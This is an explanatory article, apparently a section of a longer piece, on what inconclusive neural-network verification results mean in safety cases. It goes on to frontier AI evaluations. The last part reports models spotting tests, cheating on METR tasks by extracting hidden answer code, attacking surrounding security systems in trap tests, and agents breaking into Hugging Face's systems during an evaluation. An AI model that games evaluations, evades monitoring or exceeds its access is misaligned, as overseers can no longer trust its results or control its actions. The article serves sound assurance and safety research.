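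*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a lighter kind of run-time protection, an added component that checks each output against the safety rules for the current input and changes the output if it breaks one. The paper reports a safety guarantee for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which is possible because at every input some output satisfies all the rules that apply there. Checking one output is simple enough that the answer is never "unknown". But the check treats the measured input as exact, so it doesn't cover nearby states that a sensor error could hide, and it enforces only the rules it is given.

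### What to do after an "unknown"

The following order starts with the steps that leave the network and its use unchanged.

1. Search for a counterexample. A genuine one settles the property as false, and the developer can stop looking for a proof. A search that finds nothing settles nothing. Among the tools in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which covers networks that control moving systems, CORA begins with random simulations. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA confirms the violation with a rigorous analysis of that run, since a simulation can contain numerical errors.

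2. Tighten the bounds or split the open parts. This can settle the property either way, though perhaps not within a useful budget. In the 16-box example, one cut proved one open box, while in the other, splitting only narrows the search to the violating corner.

3. Try another verifier. A second tool may support an operation that the first one rejected, or its bounds may suit the network better. In the example, replacing intervals with CROWN proves one open box without a cut. If the second tool also returns "unknown", the developer has learned little about the property, because both tools may be loose in the same places.

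4. Retrain the network. Training can remove a violation or produce a network that is easier to bound, as the "deellip" results suggest. It doesn't answer the question about the old network. The earlier proofs no longer apply either, so the developer has to verify even the 13 proven boxes again.

5. Narrow the operating region. The developer can permit the network only where x ≤ 2 or y ≤ 3, which the existing proofs already cover. The system then needs a reliable way to detect that it is leaving this region. If the sensors can be wrong by 0.1, the limits on the readings have to be 1.9 and 2.9. Narrowing can also go so far that the proof is of little use. In a cruise-control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the following car's starting speed varies by less than 1%, and the proof covers only the next five seconds.

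6. Add a fallback for the parts that remain open. The property stays undecided there, but the system no longer depends on it. The developer still has to show that the backup is safe in those parts and that the switch to it works. For the hybrid ACAS Xu, the backup is a table that authorities already recognise, but few other uses of neural networks have one.

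## How much an unknown result should count in a safety argument

Some regions may still be undecided after all these steps, and somebody then has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. The reasons often go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Where a verdict enters the argument

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this network never gives dangerous advice", and breaks it down into smaller claims until each rests on evidence, such as a test report or a verifier's output. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate what the evidence is from what it means. For a verifier, the first claim is only that the program returned "unsat" for a certain file, and the second is that no input in the region leads to dangerous advice. The second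 follows from the first only under certain conditions, which they record in a *sideclaim*. Here the verifier has to be sound, the file has to describe the right region and requirement, and the deployed network has to behave like the one in the file.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. A counterexample is a rebutting defeater, while a newly discovered bug in the verifier is an undercutting one, because the claim may still be true but its proof no longer counts. An "unknown" is at most an undercutting defeater, because it leaves the claim unproven in one region without giving a direct reason to think it false there.

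### Three ways to count an "unknown"

A region is safe if the property holds throughout it, and unsafe otherwise. Suppose that 80 of 100 regions are safe and that a sound verifier proves 85% of those, or 68. A falsifier finds counterexamples in 95% of the 20 unsafe regions, or 19. That leaves 13 unknowns, 12 safe and one unsafe, and the developer can't tell which one is unsafe.

The most cautious policy is to count all 13 unknown results as failures, as certified accuracy does. With a sound verifier, this policy never accepts an unsafe region. But it rejects 12 safe regions to exclude one unsafe region, and a report of "32 failures" combines 19 known faults, which need repair, with 13 unknown results, which may need only a better tool.

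Another policy is to treat an "unknown" as no evidence and rely on tests, but this ignores that a search has already looked for a counterexample in each of these regions and found none. The chance that an undecided region is unsafe is now 1 in 13, down from 1 in 5 before the run. Tests also can't show that there are no violations, only that violations are rare.

The remaining option is to treat an "unknown" as weak evidence and calculate its weight.

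### The weight from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an undecided region is unsafe. Let q be the share of regions that are unsafe, f the share of those in which the falsifier finds a counterexample, and v the share of safe regions that the verifier proves. Then

P(unsafe, given "unknown") = q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − v)].

The table keeps q at 20% and v at 85% and changes only the falsifier.

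| Unsafe regions the falsifier finds | Unsafe regions left | Safe regions left | Chance that an "unknown" is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 12 | 1/13, about 8% |
| 85% | 3 | 12 | 3/15, or 20% |
| 50% | 10 | 12 | 10/22, about 45% |
| None | 20 | 12 | 20/32, about 63% |

For a given verifier and mix of regions, the meaning of an "unknown" therefore depends on how good the search for counterexamples was. In the second row, f equals v and the chance is the same 20% as before the run, so an "unknown" is no evidence either way. It counts in favour of safety if the search is better than this, and against safety if the search is worse.

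The better the verifier, the more likely each remaining "unknown" is to be unsafe. If the verifier proved 99% of the safe regions instead of 85%, on average only 0.8 safe regions would remain unknown along with the one unsafe region, and the chance that a given unknown is unsafe would rise from 8% to 56%. The system would be no more dangerous, because it would still have the same unsafe region. A safety case should therefore give both the number of unknowns and the chance that each is unsafe.

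These rates can vary widely even for one tool. In the 2026 competition, about 10% of SuperSimple's unknowns on ACAS Xu were false, compared with more than 90% on SoundnessBench, where its attack found no counterexamples. Applying the rate from one of these benchmarks to the other would give a badly wrong estimate.

For a new network, nobody knows q, f or v. A team could estimate f by planting counterexamples, as Zhou and colleagues did, and counting how many the search finds. But that estimate holds only for counterexamples about as hard to find as the planted ones. The calculation is most useful for trying several plausible values. If the conclusion changes when f drops from 95% to 50%, the team needs a better search before relying on the result.

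### Why the undecided cases are not a random sample

Extrapolating from the settled regions to the unknown ones can overestimate or underestimate how many are unsafe. In the example, 68 of the 87 settled regions are safe, or 78%, which suggests that about three of the 13 unknown regions are unsafe. The true number is one. With the falsifier that finds only half the unsafe regions, 68 of 78 settled regions are safe, or 87%, which suggests that about three of the 22 unknown regions are unsafe. The true number is then ten. The weaker falsifier raises the safe share of the settled regions because it leaves more of the unsafe regions unknown.

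The extrapolation fails because the verifier and the falsifier both settle the easy cases. Suppose the lowest margin in the 100 regions ranges evenly from −0.2 to 0.8, so that 20 regions are unsafe. If the verifier's bounds are always 0.12 too low, it proves that the 68 regions with a lowest margin above 0.12 are safe. If the falsifier finds every violation deeper than 0.01, it refutes 19. The 13 unknowns are the regions with a lowest margin between −0.01 and 0.12.

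So even the safe regions that get an "unknown" verdict are close to a violation. Rounding in the deployed network or a small sensor error is more likely to cause a failure there than in a region with a margin of 0.5. In real cases, though, a verifier can return "unknown" for a region with a large margin because many neurons are unstable there, and an "unknown" caused by an unsupported layer may be unrelated to the margin.

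### How much a "verified" verdict should count

A "verified" verdict also leaves some doubt, because the verifier may be wrong. Suppose it wrongly verifies 10% of the unsafe regions that the falsifier missed. With the falsifier that finds 95% of unsafe regions, this adds an average of 0.1 wrong proofs to 68 correct ones, an error rate of about 0.15%. With the falsifier that finds 50%, it adds one wrong proof, and the error rate is 1.4%. A better falsifier therefore makes proofs more trustworthy too. On small transformers, the 2023 version of Marabou verified 19 of 20 false properties. A verifier that faulty, combined with the weaker falsifier, would produce an average of 9.5 wrong proofs among 77.5, or 12%.

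These averages don't show that a programming error usually affects several regions at once. A bug in how the verifier handles one type of layer can invalidate every proof for networks with that type of layer. If an assessor puts the chance of such a bug at 2%, proving another thousand regions with the same verifier doesn't reduce that chance.

The property being verified may also be wrong. Rushby's *Logic and Epistemology* gives the example of a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 whose software was "correct" but not "perfect", meaning that it met its specification but still had a fault that could cause a critical failure. More proofs against the same specification can't show that it left something out.

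### When a proof and tests support the same claim

Tests and proofs have different weaknesses, so assessors often want both. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much combining them helps. The claim in their model is that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. The argument for this claim combines a run of tests without a failure and a formal verification of the system.

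The tests depend on an *oracle*, which decides whether each result is acceptable, and the proof depends on the specification. Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification. If the specification is right, a perfect system still fails verification with probability α, and a faulty one passes with probability ξ. For a network verifier, an "unknown" on a true property would contribute to α, and a wrong proof would contribute to ξ.

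In one of their examples, α is 1%, ξ is 4%, and the system passes 4,602 tests. The proof alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, as do the tests alone, and together they leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would give 1.4%. Almost nine tenths of the 4.5% comes from the possibility that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, in which case neither the proof nor the tests would reveal a problem. Network verification is especially exposed to this because the falsifier and the verifier usually read the same property file, so an error in that file makes both check the wrong property.

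Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a successful proof lowers confidence. The assessor starts out 80.0% confident in the claim. A proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%. The assessor believes only about 1% of systems built to a correct specification are perfect, so a successful proof is very unlikely if the specification is right but certain if it is wrong. The proof therefore raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

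Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts hold such beliefs. But a surprising success, such as ACT's 200 proofs about vision transformers, is likewise partly a reason to examine the tool.

### Possibly perfect software

A proof is meant to show that something never happens, while a safety target is usually a failure rate. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connects the two using Littlewood's idea that software can be "possibly perfect" and that an assessor can assign a probability that it is imperfect.

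Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyze a system in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. One inspiration was the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults, but the backup is much simpler. If two ordinary channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers can't claim one failure in a million demands for the pair, because demands that make one channel fail tend to be hard for the other too.

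The calculation is easier if the simple channel may be perfect. Let pA be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand and pB the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. Whether the simple channel contains a fault is settled before any demand arrives, so it doesn't affect the chance that the complex channel fails on this one. Even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does, the system fails with probability at most pA × pB. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement:

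C + pA × pB.

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which gives a bound of 0.00002 when pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still depend on each other. For example, if one channel fails in testing, the assessor could come to doubt the requirements for both.

Suppose the simple channel is a small neural network and one of its regions is undecided, with a 1/13 chance of being unsafe. Then pB rises from 1% to about 9%, and the bound becomes almost five times as large. With eight such independent regions, pB would be about 48% and the bound about 24 times as large. A few unknowns can therefore undermine a claim that the channel is perfect, even if the system almost never enters those regions.

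### Two tools as two witnesses

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the benefit of independent evidence by multiplying doubts. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and static analysis a 10% doubt, the two together leave 0.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% confident that the two are independent enough, overall confidence drops from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is below the 95% from testing alone. In their view, combining different kinds of evidence adds little when confidence in their independence is low.

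Two network verifiers may share much of their risk of error because they use the same library or solver. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being wrong about a property. If their errors were independent, the chance that both are wrong would be 0.25%. But if four of the five percentage points come from a shared library, that chance is about 4%, so the second tool reduces the risk of error by only a fifth. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a source of error in this way when both relied on auto_LiRPA's faulty bounds for average pooling.

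Different searches can also miss the same unsafe regions. In the earlier example, two independent falsifiers that each find half the unsafe regions would together find three quarters of them, lowering the chance that an "unknown" is unsafe from 45% to 29%. If both miss the same regions, the chance stays at 45%.

### Residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed their method of calculating confidence for Assurance 2.0, a way of writing and assessing safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) presents this approach partly as a response to autonomous systems based on machine learning, which its developers had found hard to assess with existing practice. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters, and only then estimate confidence in numbers. The developer has to resolve each defeater or accept it as a *residual doubt*, with reasons for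 thinking that the risk is negligible.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk. Significant doubts aren't really residual, because the developer has to deal with them. A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many together may not be. Their example is a static analyser that leaves some proof obligations for people to review, where "10 might be OK, but not 100". Minor doubts are manageable when their number and combined severity stay below the threshold of concern. Negligible doubts, such as warnings about coding style, don't matter even in large numbers.

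A network's undecided input regions resemble those proof obligations. Whether eight such regions are manageable depends on how often the system enters them and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

A simpler method is to count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a "Baconian probability", written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x is the number resolved. If a developer treats each of 100 regions as a possible defeater and resolves 92, the score is 92|100. The notation shows that eight regions remain open, but it doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. It also counts a region the system enters daily the same as one it may never enter.

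### Weighting regions by use

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) addresses this by combining evidence about small cells of the input space with the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In its simplest form, the calculation adds up one product for each cell:

chance of a failure = sum of (share of use × failure rate in the cell).

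The collision-avoidance network from the certification example had 90 proven regions, two refuted and eight undecided. Suppose these groups account for 98%, 0.5% and 1.5% of encounters. If the company assumes that the network always fails in regions without a proof, the chance of a failure is 2% per encounter. Using a safe backup in the two refuted regions reduces this to 1.5%.

Testing can reduce the remaining contribution from the eight undecided regions. Littlewood and Wright cite 4,602 tests without a failure as enough for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, assuming every rate was equally likely before testing. If the company runs that many tests on typical encounters from these regions and sees no failure, their contribution falls to 1.5% of 0.001, or 15 failures per million encounters. Unknown results that would rule out a claim of perfection therefore matter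 much less for a claim about the failure rate.

The calculation so far assumes that all 90 proofs are valid. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the case in which the argument itself may be wrong:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ the risk if it is right and R₂ the risk without it. Let P be 99% and R₁ 15 per million. If 4,602 further tests across all encounters support a failure rate of 0.001 without any help from the proofs, R is about 25 per million. Of these, ten come from the 1% doubt about the proofs. If the company has dropped those tests and can't rule out that the network always fails, R is about 10,000 per million. In that case, a small doubt about the "verified" regions matters far more than all eight unknowns.

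The result is only as accurate as the operational profile. If the undecided regions account for 15% of encounters instead of 1.5%, they contribute ten times as much to it.

### Objections to numbers

Some assessors distrust numerical confidence figures altogether. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence and constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible results. In one example, two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the stronger claim with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

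Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, since ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. That reply works less well for network verification, where a verifier can split one proven box into ten parts, each as certain as the whole. Weighting by use avoids the problem, because the ten parts share the weight of the original box. In a related example, many strong claims hide one weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that anyone using Assurance 2.0 would reject that argument as unsound before calculating an average.

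There is historical evidence both for and against expressing confidence as numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers were worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the words "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. Their method sets no general threshold, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that practitioners have to propose one for each system. The figures are most useful for finding the assumption that matters most, which in the collision-avoidance example is the decision to drop the tests in the proven regions.

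### A short argument with undecided cases

The company's argument might read as follows, with the same invented figures.

Claim: in service, the system gives unacceptable advice in at most 25 of every million encounters.

1. In 90 regions, covering 98% of encounters, a verifier proved that the network's advice is acceptable. A separate checker with its own code confirmed the proofs, and a calculated bound on rounding extends them to the deployed network.
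2. In two regions, covering 0.5%, the verifier found counterexamples. The network doesn't operate there, and a backup that the authority has already accepted gives the advice.
3. In eight regions, covering 1.5%, the verifier reached no verdict within one hour per region. A search that finds 95% of planted counterexamples found none, and the network passed 4,602 tests on typical encounters from these regions.
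4. The whole system passed another 4,602 tests on typical encounters from all regions. These limit the risk if the proofs are wrong, which the assessors consider 1% likely.

Some doubt remains because the claim assumes that the property describes acceptable advice and that the shares of encounters are right. Each set of tests also supports its limit with only 99% confidence. If each undecided region has a 1 in 13 chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, there is a 47% chance that at least one contains a violation. The company accepts this because encounters in those regions are rare and the tests limit how often a violation could occur. It will review the decision if the frequency of those encounters or the limits from the tests change.

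## Inconclusive results in safety decisions about frontier AI models

*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They accept almost any text, so their developers can't divide the inputs into a small number of regions and prove a property in most of them. Developers rely mainly on tests, and have had to decide what to do when the tests neither confirm nor rule out a danger.

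### How far formal verification reaches

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues describe properties for it that allow changes to as little as one pixel or as much as all 150,528 input values. Language models are usually transformers, and the competition's vision transformers are far smaller than VGG-16. Each has two or three layers and three attention heads, which weigh pieces of the input against each other.

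The region and the property are harder to deal with than the number of parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16. A typical image property covers a small box around one photograph, while "the model never helps anyone build a biological weapon" covers every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. There is also no known formula for h that is positive exactly when an answer is harmless.

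Researchers have therefore tried to prove narrower statements. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. They proved this for one head in GPT-2's first layer on all 60 test sentences at the smallest change they tried, but on only one sentence for another head that earlier research had put in the same category.

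Zhang, Huang and colleagues certified 41.1% of cases on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, taking about 45 minutes per sample. An attack found no violation in 90.9% of cases, which leaves about half undecided. The changes they allowed were typically only 3% to 7% of the smallest change that would turn one token into another, so the allowed inputs included no other sentence. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates part of its error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. The resulting error bound can be too small, so certificates that rely on it are weaker than proofs, although Zhang, Huang and colleagues call all their certificates sound and a search of 450 cases found no counterexample.

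Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the stand-in networks that researchers use to translate a model's internal activity into readable labels, or features. They allowed larger changes to the input, such as replacing words with synonyms. They checked each layer separately because, they write, verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. In one layer of GPT-2, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Loose bounds may explain some of this, but the model was also fragile. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases.

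### When a valid bound is too weak to use

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a property over every possible input, but for a tiny transformer with about 8,300 parameters. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest, so there are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough for a program to try them all. The researchers then looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how the model works. The table gives averages over 151 trained models.

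| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify one component and bound the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

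All five bounds are valid, but the last is useless, because almost any model has an accuracy above 0.0003%.

Bounding the parts separately loses precision for the same reason that intervals do. If one part contributes y to a score and another contributes 10 − y, with y between 0 and 10, the total is always 10. The separate lower bounds add up to 0 because each uses a different value of y. The correction moves most of the second part's dependence on y into the first before taking the minimum.

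Errors can also compound, as they do when intervals pass through many layers. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices, each simplification introduced only a small error, but the bound on the combined effect of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real effect. They did not know of a short argument for why the errors mostly did not build up.

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapt methods for training large models to address another limit, the memory of a single graphics processor. More memory lets a verifier handle a larger network but doesn't by itself tighten the bounds. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), getting useful bounds from compact proofs generally requires explaining the mechanism inside the model. The models that Gross and colleagues could explain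 well enough had one layer and one attention head.

### Evaluations as falsifiers

In an *evaluation*, testers give a model tasks, such as attacking a computer system in a test environment, and record what it does. An evaluation for a dangerous ability works much like a falsifier. If the model writes a program that breaks into an up-to-date web browser, testers can confirm this by running the program. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says developers' policies call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities. Trying to do this reduces doubt about what a failure means but can't remove it.

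The comparison with neural network verification is weaker when the safety claim is vague. A single counterexample refutes "for all x in C, h(x) > 0". OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. One working attack proves that the model can carry out that attack, but someone still has to judge how many systems count as "many".

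Testers may also not know what to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. The company's existing evaluations had not captured these failures, and it paused access to the model. The evaluations had left out a whole kind of behaviour, whereas a falsifier can miss a counterexample even within the region it is set to search.

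A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A language model can pick up signs of a test from its instructions and surroundings, whereas an image classifier cannot respond to the purpose of an image. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR found the model's visible faults partly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection.

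OpenAI set traps to reveal whether a model attacks the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents this as a sign of better alignment, meaning that the model acts more as its developers intend. That may well be right, but a model that was only better at spotting traps would produce the same result, so the test needs support from evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model.

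### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Many evaluations estimate how capable a model is, and such an estimate does not correspond to any of a verifier's three verdicts. METR's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

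| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Repeating the same tasks would do little to reconcile the first and last rows, because they use different definitions of success. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest reading put the model roughly level with Anthropic's existing Claude Opus 4.6.

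METR still reached a conclusion about safety, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. METR looked for this other evidence because it took the inconclusive measurement as a sign of neither danger nor safety. OpenAI supplied part of the evidence, and its communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

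### Decisions to act before the answer is known

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger protections known as ASL-3, but it applied them as a precaution. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The protections included classifiers that block dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

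The rule effectively treats an "unknown" near the threshold as if the model had crossed it, but it doesn't do so for every model. Anthropic had determined that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, and it ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3 for Opus 4. In a discussion of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked how a model that had reached the level differed from one treated as if it had. Both get the same protections, but the second hasn't been shown to have reached the level. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the measures if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

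OpenAI has made similar decisions about cybersecurity. In December 2025, Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* reported that the company was assuming its new models could reach High, the level below Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability for Astra. OpenAI tightened Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all agentic use of the model, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

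OpenAI also held back some training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest planned run. Besides the doubt about Astra, another reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July. The run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

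On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led work, the model broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

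OpenAI still released Astra two days after that finding. Its argument now depended on its safeguards instead of on the model's limits, and much of the evidence for safeguards also comes from searches that may miss something. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions. Classifiers, monitoring and other layers have to deal with the rest, and OpenAI planned to have its own testers attack the system further to look for gaps.

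### What safety-case proposals require

If a safety policy with thresholds requires action only when a test finds a dangerous ability, a poor test can miss the ability and allow a release. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk. An unanswered question about a dangerous ability leaves a gap in the developer's argument, which other evidence or safeguards must fill. Anthropic's "sufficiently far below" rule has a similar effect within a threshold policy.

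The proposal covers training as well as release. This matters because a model like Astra could cause harm through its own unauthorised actions before any customer has access.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context". A developer with an open question can therefore narrow that context, as engineers do when they restrict a network's operating region. For example, OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. A developer who does this must then show that the restriction holds, which is harder for a model that accepts any text than for a controller with two numerical inputs.

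These proposals are not yet a settled method. *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but lists methodology and implementation among the open research questions.

### For and against a precautionary default

The main argument for treating an "unknown" as dangerous is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, L the loss if it does and the developer takes no precautions, and c the cost of the precautions. If the precautions would prevent the whole loss, they are worth taking when

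pL > c.

If L is 100 times c, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic said acting early let it develop and refine its protections before it needed them. In Astra's case, the doubt proved justified within four weeks, and OpenAI had already strengthened its controls by then.

One case can't show how often such doubts are justified, though. Nobody has reliable values for p or L, so a developer can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough L.

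Restricting a model when its safety is unconfirmed also burdens people who would use it to prevent harm. OpenAI expects its checks on Astra to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to security. The company applies the same default to internal security alerts. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process concerned, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This limits the damage from a real incident, but it interrupts research whenever staff take longer than 30 minutes to identify a false alarm.

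A more basic objection is that the doubt may never end. A successful attack can show that a model has an ability, as it did for Astra, but no number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks one. Temporary measures can then become permanent, and if every new model gets the same warning, the warning no longer helps anyone tell the models apart.

A developer can reduce this problem by stating in advance what evidence would justify lifting the measures. For example, it could list simpler tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, and treat consistent failure on them as evidence that the model is well below the threshold. This works best for weak models, because more capable models reliably fail fewer of these tasks. It also assumes that the model is trying to succeed, which is harder to establish once the model can recognise a test.
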